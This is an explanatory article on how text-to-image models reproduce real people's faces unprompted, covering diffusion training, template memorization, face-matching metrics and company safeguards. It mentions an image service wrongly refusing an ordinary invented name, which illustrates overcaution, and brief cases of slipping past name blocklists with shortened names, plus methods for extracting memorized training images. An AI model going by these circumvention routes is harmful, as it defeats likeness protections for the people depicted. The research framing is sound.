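# When image generators produce real people nobody asked for

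## What does it mean for a model to leak someone's identity?

In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) gave an image generator the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt". The generator produced a picture with a real person's face, although the prompt hadn't mentioned that person.

The generator was a text-to-image model, a program that turns a written request (the prompt) into a new picture. Developers build such models from large collections of captioned images, many of them taken from the web. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, puts the collection used for OpenAI's DALL-E 2 at roughly 650 million image-caption pairs. Such collections include pictures of senators, singers, shop models and many people with no public role. Identity leakage means that a model's output shows a recognizable real person because the model learned that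 person from its training data, rather than by chance resemblance.

### From noise to a picture

Most research on identity leakage concerns diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes these models in terms of two processes. The first gradually turns an image into noise, and the second, which the model learns, reverses the first.

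In a single training step, the software takes a captioned photo, picks a noise level at random and mixes in that much random static. If x₀ is the photo and ε the static, the damaged image is

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level rises. At a = 0.64 the mixture is 0.8 times the photo plus 0.6 times the static, and a viewer could still make out a face. At a = 0.01 it is 0.1 times the photo plus 0.995 times the static, and a viewer would see almost nothing. The network receives the damaged image, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of ε. The software then measures the squared difference between the estimate and the true static, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this over the whole collection.

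A separate language network converts the caption into a text embedding, a set of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. Cross-attention layers in the image network let each part of the picture draw on the relevant parts of the text. The training captions may differ from those on the original web pages. Shirvani recounts that for DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained a separate captioning model and rewrote the training captions. Many systems also run the whole procedure on a compressed version of the image, four or eight times smaller on each side, and a decoder expands the result at the end.

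To estimate the static covering a half-visible face, the network has to know something about what faces look like and which faces go with which words. Training error falls whether the network learns about faces in general or about one particular face, and nothing in the formula steers it toward general learning.

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise with no photo underneath. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the two steps repeat. The broad layout emerges before the fine detail. A different random start, or seed, gives a different picture.

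Most systems strengthen the influence of the prompt with a technique that its inventors named classifier-free guidance. During training, developers withhold the caption in a share of cases, so the same network can estimate the noise with or without text. At generation time the software combines the two estimates as

(1 + w) × (estimate with text) − w × (estimate without text)

Suppose the estimates for one pixel are 0.5 with the text and 0.3 without it, and w is 3. The result is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above both estimates. Guidance exaggerates the difference the text makes, so the picture more closely matches what the model associates with the text, including a face.

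### Why such a model does not simply copy

Memorization means that a model retains specific training material well enough to reproduce it recognizably. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) explain that, in theory, a diffusion model that minimized its training error perfectly would generate near-exact copies of its training images. They also distinguish two qualities that people tend to confuse, novelty (the absence of copying) and fidelity (resemblance to real images). A model that only copies its training images has perfect fidelity but no novelty, while one that generates pure static has perfect novelty but no fidelity.

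Marion and Wu argue that practical models do both mainly because developers stop training early enough. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, so with a huge collection, no reasonable training run would last long enough to reach that point. In their experiments on small pictures, with between 2,048 and 16,384 training images, copying began later with more data and earlier with larger models. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that models trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, began to fit their training photos better than unseen ones some time before they began to reproduce the training photos.

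A model can be biased toward its training images without copying them outright. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) examined the predictions a diffusion model makes partway through generating an image. With longer training and larger models, those predictions became more similar to the training images relative to images kept out of training, although their similarity to the latter did not fall.

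These results describe a dataset as a whole, so they are weak evidence that any one person in it is safe. Even when a dataset is far too large for a model to memorize in general, some pictures can recur so often that the model memorizes them.

### What a vague prompt leaves open

A prompt specifies some features of a picture, and the model fills in the rest. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that image generators always return an image, even for words missing from their training data. Simonen and colleagues analyzed more than 750,000 Midjourney pictures and found that unrelated prompts sometimes lead to nearly the same picture, which they call a default image. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish of scavenged leftovers, might yield a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. Simonen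 and colleagues attribute such defaults largely to generic or frequent visual patterns, which the model uses when the prompt gives little guidance.

Familiar words in a prompt can lead an image generator to depict a specific person. For example, adding "trump", or even just "donald", to a Midjourney prompt may produce images of Donald Trump in many different contexts.

The T-shirt prompt fits this account. "Blue" and "T-shirt" specify a color and a garment but not a wearer. If the training pictures that go with those words usually show someone wearing the shirt, the generated picture will tend to show someone too. When those training pictures include thousands of different faces, the random start determines which of countless possible faces appears, and it usually isn't a real person's. But if the same face appears in them again and again, many random starts can produce that face.

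### Named, descriptive and generic prompts

How surprising a real face is depends on the prompt. A named prompt contains the person's name, as in "High quality image of Elon Musk". A descriptive prompt names nobody but gives details that fit one person, such as "the president of France at a podium". A model with old training data may draw a previous president instead. A generic prompt, such as "a famous pop-star" or "blue T-shirt", names nobody and would fit many people or no one in particular. "donald" on its own is closer to generic than to named, because many people have that name.

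Someone who types a person's full name has asked for that person's likeness, though generating it can still be harmful or unlawful. When the prompt is descriptive or generic, any real person who appears was not explicitly requested and comes from associations inside the model.

Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Understanding (Un)Intended Memorization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, made a similar distinction based on what the user expects. Generating Musk's face from his name is "explicit intended" memorization. Their example of "implicit intended" memorization is a photo of Istanbul that shows minarets and the Bosphorus, which the prompt doesn't mention but a user would expect. Generating an officeholder's face from the title of the office is a similar case. "Unintended" memorization covers features that neither the prompt nor any related topic would lead a user to expect, such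 as the face of the stranger in the T-shirt. These categories depend only on the user's expectations, however, so an image of the president can count as intended even if the president never agreed to it.

Naseh and colleagues also propose a frequency test. A model has memorized a feature for a given text if at least δ percent of the pictures it generates from different random starts contain that feature, where δ depends on the application. This test works for a face that recurs often, but it can miss rare cases. Yarkoni and colleagues traced some generated pictures to a particular source even though each picture had appeared only once.

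### Four ways a face can get into the picture

A near-copy of a training photo is the easiest outcome to recognize. Yarkoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues in which the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" could return a verbatim copy of an existing photo. The user had asked for Lotz, so only the copying was unexpected.

When a model copies a training image, the copy is often partial. In template memorization, a model memorizes the part that many near-identical training images share. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 2 with prompts already known to trigger memorization. Of 1,576 generated pictures, 1,184 closely resembled some image in the comparison set, but only 40 resembled the image whose caption had been matched to the prompt. The set included 65 pictures of the same room with different flooring, and a prompt would reproduce the room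 without the matching floor. If the pictures had instead shown one person in different shirts, the template would include that person's face. Researchers usually use an image-similarity score to distinguish template memorization from verbatim memorization, in which the model copies the whole image. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a cutoff of 0.7 between the two.

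A model can also put a known face into a new scene, such as a singer at a bus stop where no one ever photographed her. No single training photo matches the picture, so a detector that compares whole images is likely to find nothing. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "identity memorization" for a model's reproduction of a specific real identity that it learned in training, whether or not the output copies a photo.

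A generated picture can also blend details from different real photos. Yarkoni and colleagues found one with a tattoo from one photo and hair from another. Whether a blend leaks anyone's identity depends on how much of one person survives in it. A distinctive tattoo may be enough for friends to recognize someone but useless to a face recognition system.

Finally, the face may be an invention that happens to resemble someone. Alper and colleagues use the term "identity fabrication" for a plausible face generated from general cues, and they demonstrate it with misspelled names. The prompt "Jodie Foster" produces the actor's face, while "Jolie Fuster" produces an invented face that suits the name. With billions of people alive, many invented faces must look like somebody. Such a resemblance isn't a leak, but a single picture may not be enough to tell the two apart.

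### Comparing faces with numbers

To compare thousands of generated faces with photos of real people, researchers use face recognition networks. Such a network converts a face into a face embedding, a list of numbers (usually several hundred) that comes out similar for different photos of the same person. The standard comparison is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

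cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

In a simplified example, each embedding has three numbers and a vector length of 1, so calculating the similarity score requires no division. A photo of a real person has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). One generated face has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), which gives a score of 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. Another has (0, 0.28, 0.96), which gives 0 + 0.224 + 0, or about 0.22. The match threshold is the score above which two faces count as the same person. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first generated face matches the photo. With a threshold of 0.2, both do. A published count of "recognized" faces therefore depends on the threshold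 and on how often that threshold wrongly pairs two strangers.

Real scores are lower than in this toy case. Alper and colleagues averaged the similarity between a photo of the actor Casey Wilson and faces generated from prompts containing her name. Two models from the Stable Diffusion XL family scored above 0.37 and produced fairly faithful likenesses, while two models from the Flux family scored below 0.07 and produced generic faces.

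The embedding score is a stand-in for human recognition, and it matches human judgments more closely for some groups than for others. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate the likeness between photos of 100 celebrities and generated versions of them. The ratings correlated with the score at 0.56 overall, 0.74 for white celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones.

A more basic limit is that the comparison needs a gallery, a set of photos of known people, and no gallery covers everyone. A test against celebrity photos, for example, cannot flag the stranger in the T-shirt.

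### Who is affected

For a politician, the main danger is a false record, a picture that shows them at an event that never happened or in a pose they never took. But a user will probably recognize the face and can decide not to publish the picture.

Performers earn money from their faces. If a generated poster shows a singer's likeness, an advertiser can use it without licensing it, and viewers may think she endorsed the product. Notoriety can also help sell products. 404 Media reported that a listing on the fast-fashion site Shein used an AI-generated image of Luigi Mangione to sell a floral shirt while he was in jail as the prime suspect in the murder of a health insurance executive. A synthetic likeness can easily be used this way, whatever prompt produced it.

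Private people have the least protection in practice. Someone who posed for a shop catalog agreed to that use, and may never learn that a model can now place their face in settings a stranger chooses. The user is unlikely to notice either, because someone who asks for a T-shirt and gets an unfamiliar face has every reason to assume the face is synthetic, and may publish the image.

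## How often do image services draw famous people nobody named?

Nobody seems to have published a rate for generic prompts alone. The closest numbers come from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards. DALL·E 3 is old by now, but before releasing it, OpenAI looked specifically for public figures in its output, including ones users had not named.

### What OpenAI found in DALL·E 3

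OpenAI gave an early version of its image generator to a small group of users on ChatGPT and Discord and analyzed more than 100,000 of their requests. It found public figures in less than 2.6% of the images, or about 3,500. That count includes people whom users had requested by name, so the number of unrequested ones can't be higher, at least among the faces OpenAI could recognize. The company gave no separate number for unrequested public figures and wrote only that they appeared occasionally. Its example of a generic prompt that sometimes produced one was "a famous pop-star".

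Other cases involved an OpenAI safeguard in which ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts before passing them to the image model, partly to remove the names of public figures. A request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became a request for "a political leader" doing the same. LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became "a professional basketball player", and Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became "a well-respected elderly black politician". The early version sometimes drew a public figure anyway, even though a description like "a professional basketball player" fits thousands of people.

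OpenAI then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. For the first, the text model GPT-4 wrote prompts that requested public figures, and OpenAI ran them through the whole service, including its safeguards. A classifier marked the images that contained a face, GPT-4 tried to identify each face, and people reviewed the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the release version, although a test of this size could easily miss a low rate.

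These prompts asked for public figures outright, so the test mainly measured how well the safeguards handled such requests. But the Kim, James and Mandela prompts were also synthetic, so some of the 2.5% may have come from prompts that no longer contained a name when they reached the image model.

The second test is more relevant to unrequested likenesses. OpenAI took 500 user-trial prompts that it had already found likely to produce public figures. These reflected real use and were less explicit than the synthetic prompts. In the release version, ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one.

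Public figures appeared for 0.7% of all prompts, but only 37.2% of prompts got past both the text and image refusals. That is roughly 1.9% (0.7 ÷ 37.2) of the cases where a user would have seen a picture. ChatGPT accepted 66.2% of the prompts, and the image component then refused a little under half of those. Some of its refusals may have been false alarms.

OpenAI published no result for the early version on the same 500 prompts, so the improvement is unknown. It also didn't separate generic prompts from descriptive ones. OpenAI picked these prompts because they had caused trouble, so the 0.7% rate would overstate the risk for an ordinary request.

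### Four presidents, all of them Trump

In the summer of 2024, the technology site Engadget asked Midjourney for a picture of the president of the United States. All four images showed Donald Trump, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024). The prompt didn't name Trump, and Joe Biden was president at the time.

In March, O'Brien (2024) had reported in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* that the service was refusing requests for fake pictures of Biden and Trump. The block still worked on direct requests after Engadget's test. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found in an August audit that Midjourney refused every request for an image of either man. But a user who typed the title of an office Trump no longer held could get his face.

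The block did catch some descriptions. When it was new, a reporter tried to get around it by asking for the 45th and 46th presidents holding hands, without naming them. Midjourney rejected the prompt with the same warning it gave for the names, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024). Perhaps its list included the numbered titles but not the plain one, or perhaps the company had loosened the filter by July.

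PetaPixel also asked two competing generators for an image of a president. DALL·E, through ChatGPT, returned generic gray-haired men, and Adobe's Firefly returned a varied set of men and women in front of American flags. So a descriptive prompt doesn't have to produce the person it describes. Engadget's result comes from one prompt and four images, which is enough to show that the failure occurred but far too little to estimate how often it did.

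### Descriptions that fit one person

In a larger study, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024, *Position*) built ImplicitBench, a set of prompts, some of which describe celebrities without naming them. They chose about 30 celebrities in each of ten professions and had GPT-4 write a short description of each person, giving about 300 prompts. They generated four images per prompt with each of six models.

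To decide whether an image showed the right person, Yang and colleagues collected five pictures of each celebrity as a gallery. They compared the generated faces with the gallery using ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, and counted a match above a fixed threshold. These are their match rates for five of the professions:

| Model | Politicians | Actors | Singers | Athletes | Poets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
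| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Midjourney | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

These rates come from descriptions, most of which fit exactly one person. The one for Taylor Swift, for example, mentions "Shake It Off" and "Love Story", and the one for George Washington calls him the first president of the United States. Anyone who types such a prompt is asking for that person without using the name. The results show that a model can often connect a description to a face, but they don't measure how often a generic prompt like "a singer on a stage" would produce Swift.

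The absolute numbers are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues do not give their match threshold, and a looser one would raise every rate in the table. Their list also includes Washington, Isaac Newton and the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai, who all died before photography existed. The gallery for these people can contain only paintings and other artworks, so a match shows a resemblance to a traditional portrait and involves no living person's likeness.

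DALL·E 3's rate of 0.51 for politicians is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own tests, in which public figures appeared in 0.7% of cases or none. The choice of people may explain part of the gap. Yang and colleagues list two politicians as samples, Washington and Abraham Lincoln, and a company worried about disinformation has less reason to block them than a sitting president. A loose threshold for counting a match could explain more of it. Yang and colleagues observed that DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 tended to draw fictitious characters who matched parts of the description, and they attributed these models' lower rates to OpenAI's privacy policies. An invented statesman in a powdered wig might still score fairly high against portraits of Washington.

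The comparison between models is probably more reliable, since the prompts and the gallery were the same for every model. The two OpenAI models had the lowest rates for politicians, actors, singers and poets, although DALL·E 2 had the highest rate for athletes. Images from the Stable Diffusion models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters, matched politicians 61% to 78% of the time. Famous people were also easier to produce than obscure ones.

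Yang and colleagues also combined descriptions of celebrities with descriptions of logos. One result showed Michael Jordan, who has a contract with Nike, wearing Adidas. A user could create a false endorsement this way without naming the athlete or the brand.

### What each safeguard can catch

Services use several kinds of safeguard, and they differ in what they examine.

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or names that the service compares with the prompt. It is fast and takes little computing power, and it catches names written exactly as listed, but small changes in wording can get past it. 404 Media found that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on DALL·E 3, rejected "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but produced pictures for "Caesar" and "Aurelius". The filter blocked two ancient Romans whose likenesses don't need protection, and it still let users generate the same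 men under shorter names. A blocklist won't catch "a famous pop-star" unless the company adds those words too, and the company can't ban every phrase that might produce a celebrity without banning much of ordinary English.

Name filters can also block requests for invented people. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google forum, a developer complained that Google's Imagen 3 had refused to draw a close-up of "John Smith", a man with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The developer had presumably picked the name because it was ordinary. The refusal came with a numerical code that Google Cloud, Google's computing service for businesses, lists under "Celebrity" as a filter on the prompt.

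Some services screen prompts with a classifier, a model that judges the meaning of a request instead of looking for fixed words. It handles descriptive prompts better than a blocklist because it can recognize that "the king of pop, known for the moonwalk" means Michael Jackson. But "a famous pop-star" doesn't refer to anyone in particular, and only the image model links those words to a particular face, so even a perfect classifier would have no reason to refuse the prompt.

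A service can rewrite a generic prompt without refusing it. ChatGPT added detail to vague requests for DALL·E 3. If "a famous pop-star" becomes a description of an invented woman with a certain age, hairstyle and outfit, fewer details are left to the image model's own associations. This may be one reason DALL·E drew an invented president where Midjourney drew Trump, although the tests do not isolate the effect of rewriting. OpenAI added this detail mainly to get better pictures and more diverse people.

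Removing names also has drawbacks. Someone who asks for a picture of Mandela for a history lesson gets an anonymous elderly politician. The service can stay closer to the request by keeping details such as his age, profession and setting, but each detail narrows the description and may lead the model to draw Mandela anyway, which the rewriting was meant to prevent. If the service removes all these details, the picture has little to do with the request.

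The added details can also introduce errors. OpenAI reported that early rewriting sometimes put people into scenes that had none. For example, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about tiny potato kings. Each added person is another face that could match a real person's. In another test, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper also changed the blurred park background.

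An output classifier checks the finished image, so it works the same way whether the prompt named a person, described one or did neither. OpenAI added one for public figures to DALL·E 3 after seeing the results of the user trial. Google Cloud's "Celebrity" category covers both prompts and finished images, and Google Cloud also lists it for Veo, its video model.

More recent figures from OpenAI show how much an image check can add. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, reports a test with prompts the company wrote to provoke many kinds of forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images violated OpenAI's policies. The checks on the prompt alone would have caught 529 of these and missed 156. The check on the image alone would have caught 598. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27.

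In the slower "thinking" mode, where the system reasons about the request first, the prompt checks caught 222 of 464 violating images (48%), while the image check caught 357 (77%). These prompts were deliberate attempts to get something forbidden, and their wording often revealed that. A generic prompt contains no such clue, so the system would have to rely almost entirely on the image check to catch an unrequested celebrity.

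An output classifier can only recognize people it has some way to identify, so it would miss the stranger in the T-shirt. It also has to find the face first. OpenAI's classifier for sexual images had trouble when only a small area of the picture was offensive. On 64 difficult images, many of that kind, it caught 64.1% when run on the center of the picture and 78.1% when run on three overlapping or adjoining sections. A classifier could similarly miss a celebrity on a poster in the background.

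The only listed filter that would protect a private person is Google Cloud's "People/Face" category, which blocks any image containing a person when the developer's settings forbid people. A shop that wants pictures of T-shirts without wearers could use it, but a fashion magazine couldn't.

### What companies allow now

OpenAI designed its DALL·E 3 filters to prevent any picture of a public figure. It dropped that aim in March 2025, when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the system could often depict a public figure from text alone and that the company would not block this for adult public figures. It still blocked some content, including erotic images and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

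Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, defended the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that the company did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection, and that anyone its models could depict should be able to join the opt-out list. She also argued that companies tend to overlook what people lose when a system refuses harmless requests. The addendum mentions education, history, satire and political speech as uses the old ban had prevented.

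That is a reasonable case for letting users request a politician by name. It is weaker for likenesses nobody requested, because a user who types "a famous pop-star" loses no chance at satire if the generator invents a singer. But the policy change affected both kinds of image. Under the DALL·E 3 policy, an output classifier was supposed to remove a real singer's face whatever the user had typed. The 2025 policy allows the same picture unless the singer has opted out or the content breaks another rule.

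An opt-out list also depends on people knowing they need it. A film star's agent may read OpenAI's announcements, but a catalog model probably won't. One reader commenting on Jang's post asked how opt-outs would work for "normal" figures.

The 2025 addendum reports no test for unrequested likenesses. It does report a bias test, in which OpenAI generated 20 images for each of a set of vague prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", and labeled the gender, race and skin tone of the people in them. Of the prompts about individuals, 46% produced more than one gender across the 20 images, and 85% produced more than one race. OpenAI could have checked the same images for recurring faces or matches with real people, but it reported only the demographic results.

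OpenAI's two system cards from 2026 focus on deliberate deception. The Images 2.0 card warns that more realistic pictures could make political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes more convincing, and it treats such pictures of real people as violations. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning. Neither card sets out a general rule on public figures or mentions the opt-out list.

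One test category in the September card covers fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but it also includes religious figures, religious satire, attempts to trick the system and other miscellaneous cases. On these prompts, the main version of the new model let through forbidden images 1.64% of the time, compared with 2.08% for Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. All of the prompts were attempts to elicit forbidden pictures. An ordinary portrait of a singer nobody requested would probably count as safe, if it came up at all. The card describes filtering the training data to reduce personal information but does not specify whether that includes faces.

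Google Cloud lists celebrity filters for businesses that use its image models, but the Gemini app seems to have had no such barrier in late 2025. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reported NewsGuard's test of the app's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, shortly after its release. It produced recognizable public figures, including Donald Trump and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, for all nine prompts that involved them. They found no public policy against such images. They also noted that OpenAI said at the time that its video generator, Sora, was designed to block living public figures who had not consented.

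One of NewsGuard's pictures also contained a famous person the prompt had not named. The testers asked for an MSNBC broadcast about a threat against two commentators, Tucker Carlson and Candace Owens. The image showed Nicolle Wallace, a real MSNBC anchor, presenting the false story, though other anchors would have fitted the prompt equally well. Chomnalez and Rubinson were testing whether the system would illustrate false claims, which it did for all 30 they tried. They did not count unrequested faces, and they describe added details of any kind in only three of the 30 cases. The Wallace image shows that the problem OpenAI noticed in 2023 still existed in leading products at the end of 2025.

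In February 2026 Google released a successor, Nano Banana 2. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists safety policies on child abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice, but none on public figures or likenesses. The card reports no test for unrequested likenesses, though it refers readers to the underlying language model's card for further safety details.

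None of these recent cards from OpenAI and Google gives a figure comparable to the 0.7% from 2023. That may be because the rate has become very low, or because the companies no longer count a likeness as a failure if their rules permit it. The published tests can't show which explanation is right.

### When a system can look a face up

Newer services can also search the web while they prepare a picture, which makes it harder to tell where a face came from. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can use live search results in its thinking mode. Google's Naina Raisinghani wrote in a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that Nano Banana 2 uses "real-time information and images from web search" to depict specific subjects more accurately.

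If a system retrieves a photo of Wallace and copies her face from it, the effect on her is the same as if the model had learned her face in training. But it isn't identity leakage, because the face did not come from the training data. Removing her from the model would not prevent it, and a test with search switched off would miss it.

Search can also turn a description into a name. Given "the president of France", a system can look up who holds the office and pass that name to the image model, which then draws the face it learned in training. ChatGPT did the reverse for DALL·E 3, replacing names with descriptions. Nano Banana 2's training data ends in January 2025, so a lookup could correct an outdated guess about who holds an office, and it would also make the picture more likely to show the real current officeholder.

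NewsGuard may have seen part of this process. One of its prompts mentioned the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel without naming her. The system produced a picture of a social media post with her full name, Julie Masino, in an invented account handle. Chomnalez and Rubinson concluded that the system had apparently run additional searches, but they did not establish whether Wallace's face came from a search or from training.

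Google has limited one of these routes. The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* reports that Nano Banana 2 can base a picture on results from Google's image search. This works well for churches, bridges and butterfly species but does not work for pictures of people. At launch, only developers could use the feature. The restriction should stop the system from copying a stranger's face from a search result, but a text search could still supply a name. Google DeepMind compared the model with and without search on visual quality and infographic accuracy, but reported no comparison for real faces.

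## How can a prompt for a T-shirt return a private person's face?

The stranger in the blue T-shirt probably entered the training data through a print-on-demand shop, where anyone can upload a design and offer it on shirts, mugs or cushions. The shop prints an item only when a customer orders one, so there is no finished shirt to photograph when the listing goes online. Instead, software pastes the design onto an existing photo of someone in a plain shirt and adjusts it to match the folds and the light.

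A shop can use the same photo for thousands of designs. The print and part of the caption change between listings, for example from "Galaxy Unisex T-Shirt" to "Floral Unisex T-Shirt", but the person, the pose, the background and the words "Unisex T-Shirt" stay the same. Yarkoni and colleagues found an archived page of the shop Redbubble from March 2021 showing different shirts against the same background. Other websites republish these pictures, which adds more repeats.

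A network that trains on listings that reuse one photo with different prints can't predict the print from the words "Unisex T-Shirt", but it can predict the person wearing the shirt. Memorizing the photo therefore reduces its error on all of those listings. *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts* (Yarkoni and Livni, 2025) gives this explanation for the T-shirt picture and builds on an earlier discovery about carpets. Sharif joined Yarkoni and Livni for the expanded 2026 version.

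### The first templates

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) looks for copied images with less computation than Carlini and colleagues used. They had generated 500 pictures for each caption and checked whether the same one kept coming back. Webster noticed that a memorized caption gives a sharp picture after a single denoising step, when an ordinary caption still gives a blur.

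Webster turned this into two tests. The first requires access to the network and measures how much one step changes the starting noise:

score = |z − D(z, c)|²

Here z is the noise, c is the caption and D(z, c) is the picture the network makes from them in one step. A high score suggests memorization. Webster computed the score for the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images in LAION-2B, the public collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, and kept the 30,000 captions with the highest scores.

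The second test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the service must let users set the number of steps. It makes four one-step pictures from different random starts, finds the edges in each, and counts the places where the same edges recur. Blurry pictures have few edges, and a memorized picture has the same ones every time. The test takes four runs of the network per caption, compared with at least 8,000 for the older method, by Webster's estimate.

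Some captions passed these tests even though the generated picture didn't match the training image paired with that caption. Webster searched the whole collection for the source and often found a product photo from an online shop, such as a furnished room that appeared repeatedly with a different carpet. The match became clear once Webster masked the carpet and compared the rest. Webster called these copies "template verbatims", and later researchers use the term "template memorization".

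Webster then tried the prompts on other models and counted the copies:

| Model | Exact copy of the captioned image | Exact copy of another image | Template copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 15 | 32 |

The counts can't be read as rates, because Webster tried only about 100 prompts on Midjourney, by hand, and tested DeepFloyd with prompts selected on Stable Diffusion 1. The last two models are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other people had trained further, and they still produced most of its copies. RealisticVision, which aims at photographic realism, produced more exact ones. Newer models can therefore reproduce pictures memorized by the older model they were built from.

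The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd had removed duplicate images before training. Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, exact copies of the captioned image fell from 71 to 4 (or to none, according to Webster's text), but template copies fell only from 45 to 21.

Ordinary duplicate removal misses templates because it compares whole pictures. Two listings with different prints are different files, so a search for identical files doesn't match them. Looser methods compare a short code or list of numbers computed from each picture, but a large, colorful print changes those too. Webster found that template images had relatively few duplicates by such a measure, and argued that they would have many if the comparison ignored the part that varies. Yarkoni and Livni found that an existing list of duplicates in LAION had missed many variants of the same shop photo.

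### Why one step can be enough

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) shows mathematically why a memorized picture can appear so early. At the first step the input is pure noise, so the prompt is the only useful information. A network that minimizes its squared error will guess the average of all the training images that fit the prompt. For "a dog on a beach", that is a blurry average of many dogs and beaches. If a caption always came with the same image during training, the average is that image.

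Their analysis covers a single image with its own caption, but the reasoning extends to templates. Suppose 1,000 listings share one photo and differ only in the print on the shirt. A pixel on the wearer's cheek is 0.8 in every listing, so its average is 0.8. A pixel inside the print is 0.1 in half of the listings and 0.9 in the other half, so its average is 0.5. The network's best first estimate is a sharp image of the person with a gray smear in place of the print, and later steps turn the smear into a blue or floral print.

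Guidance, the technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, makes the effect larger. Kim and colleagues showed that the first guided estimate of a memorized picture is close to

μ + g × (x* − μ)

where x* is the memorized image, μ is the average of the whole training collection and g is the guidance strength. If a pixel averages 0.5 over the collection and is 0.7 in the memorized image, a strength of 4 gives 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3. This overshoot pushes the half-finished picture toward the memorized one. The network's estimate without text starts from the same half-finished picture, so it can begin to lean that way as well.

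They also calculated how well the network has to know an image for this to happen. For an idealized network, the probability that the first estimate with the prompt falls within a distance r of the memorized image is at least roughly

1 − ((1 − a) / a) × (L / r²)

where a is the small share of the photo left at the highest noise level, as in the training formula, and L is the network's average error on that image and caption at that level. With a = 0.01 and r = 1, a 90% guarantee requires L to be about 0.001 or less. Errors that small are plausible for a photo the network has met thousands of times and unlikely for one it has met once.

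How Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes text may make short prompts riskier. Its text encoder, CLIP, always fills 77 positions. A prompt like "blue Unisex T-Shirt" uses only a few, and the encoder fills the rest by repeating the marker that ends the text. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that CLIP's training optimizes only the numbers at the first end marker, which come to summarize the whole prompt. The filler positions carry nearly the same numbers, so the image network receives nearly the same summary dozens of times.

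Kim and No tested this on 458 prompts that reliably produce near-exact copies. When they blanked out the words and kept the end marker and filler, the new pictures still averaged 0.42 in similarity to the original output. They count anything above 0.5 as a copy. Keeping only the words lowered the similarity to 0.04 and made the pictures incoherent.

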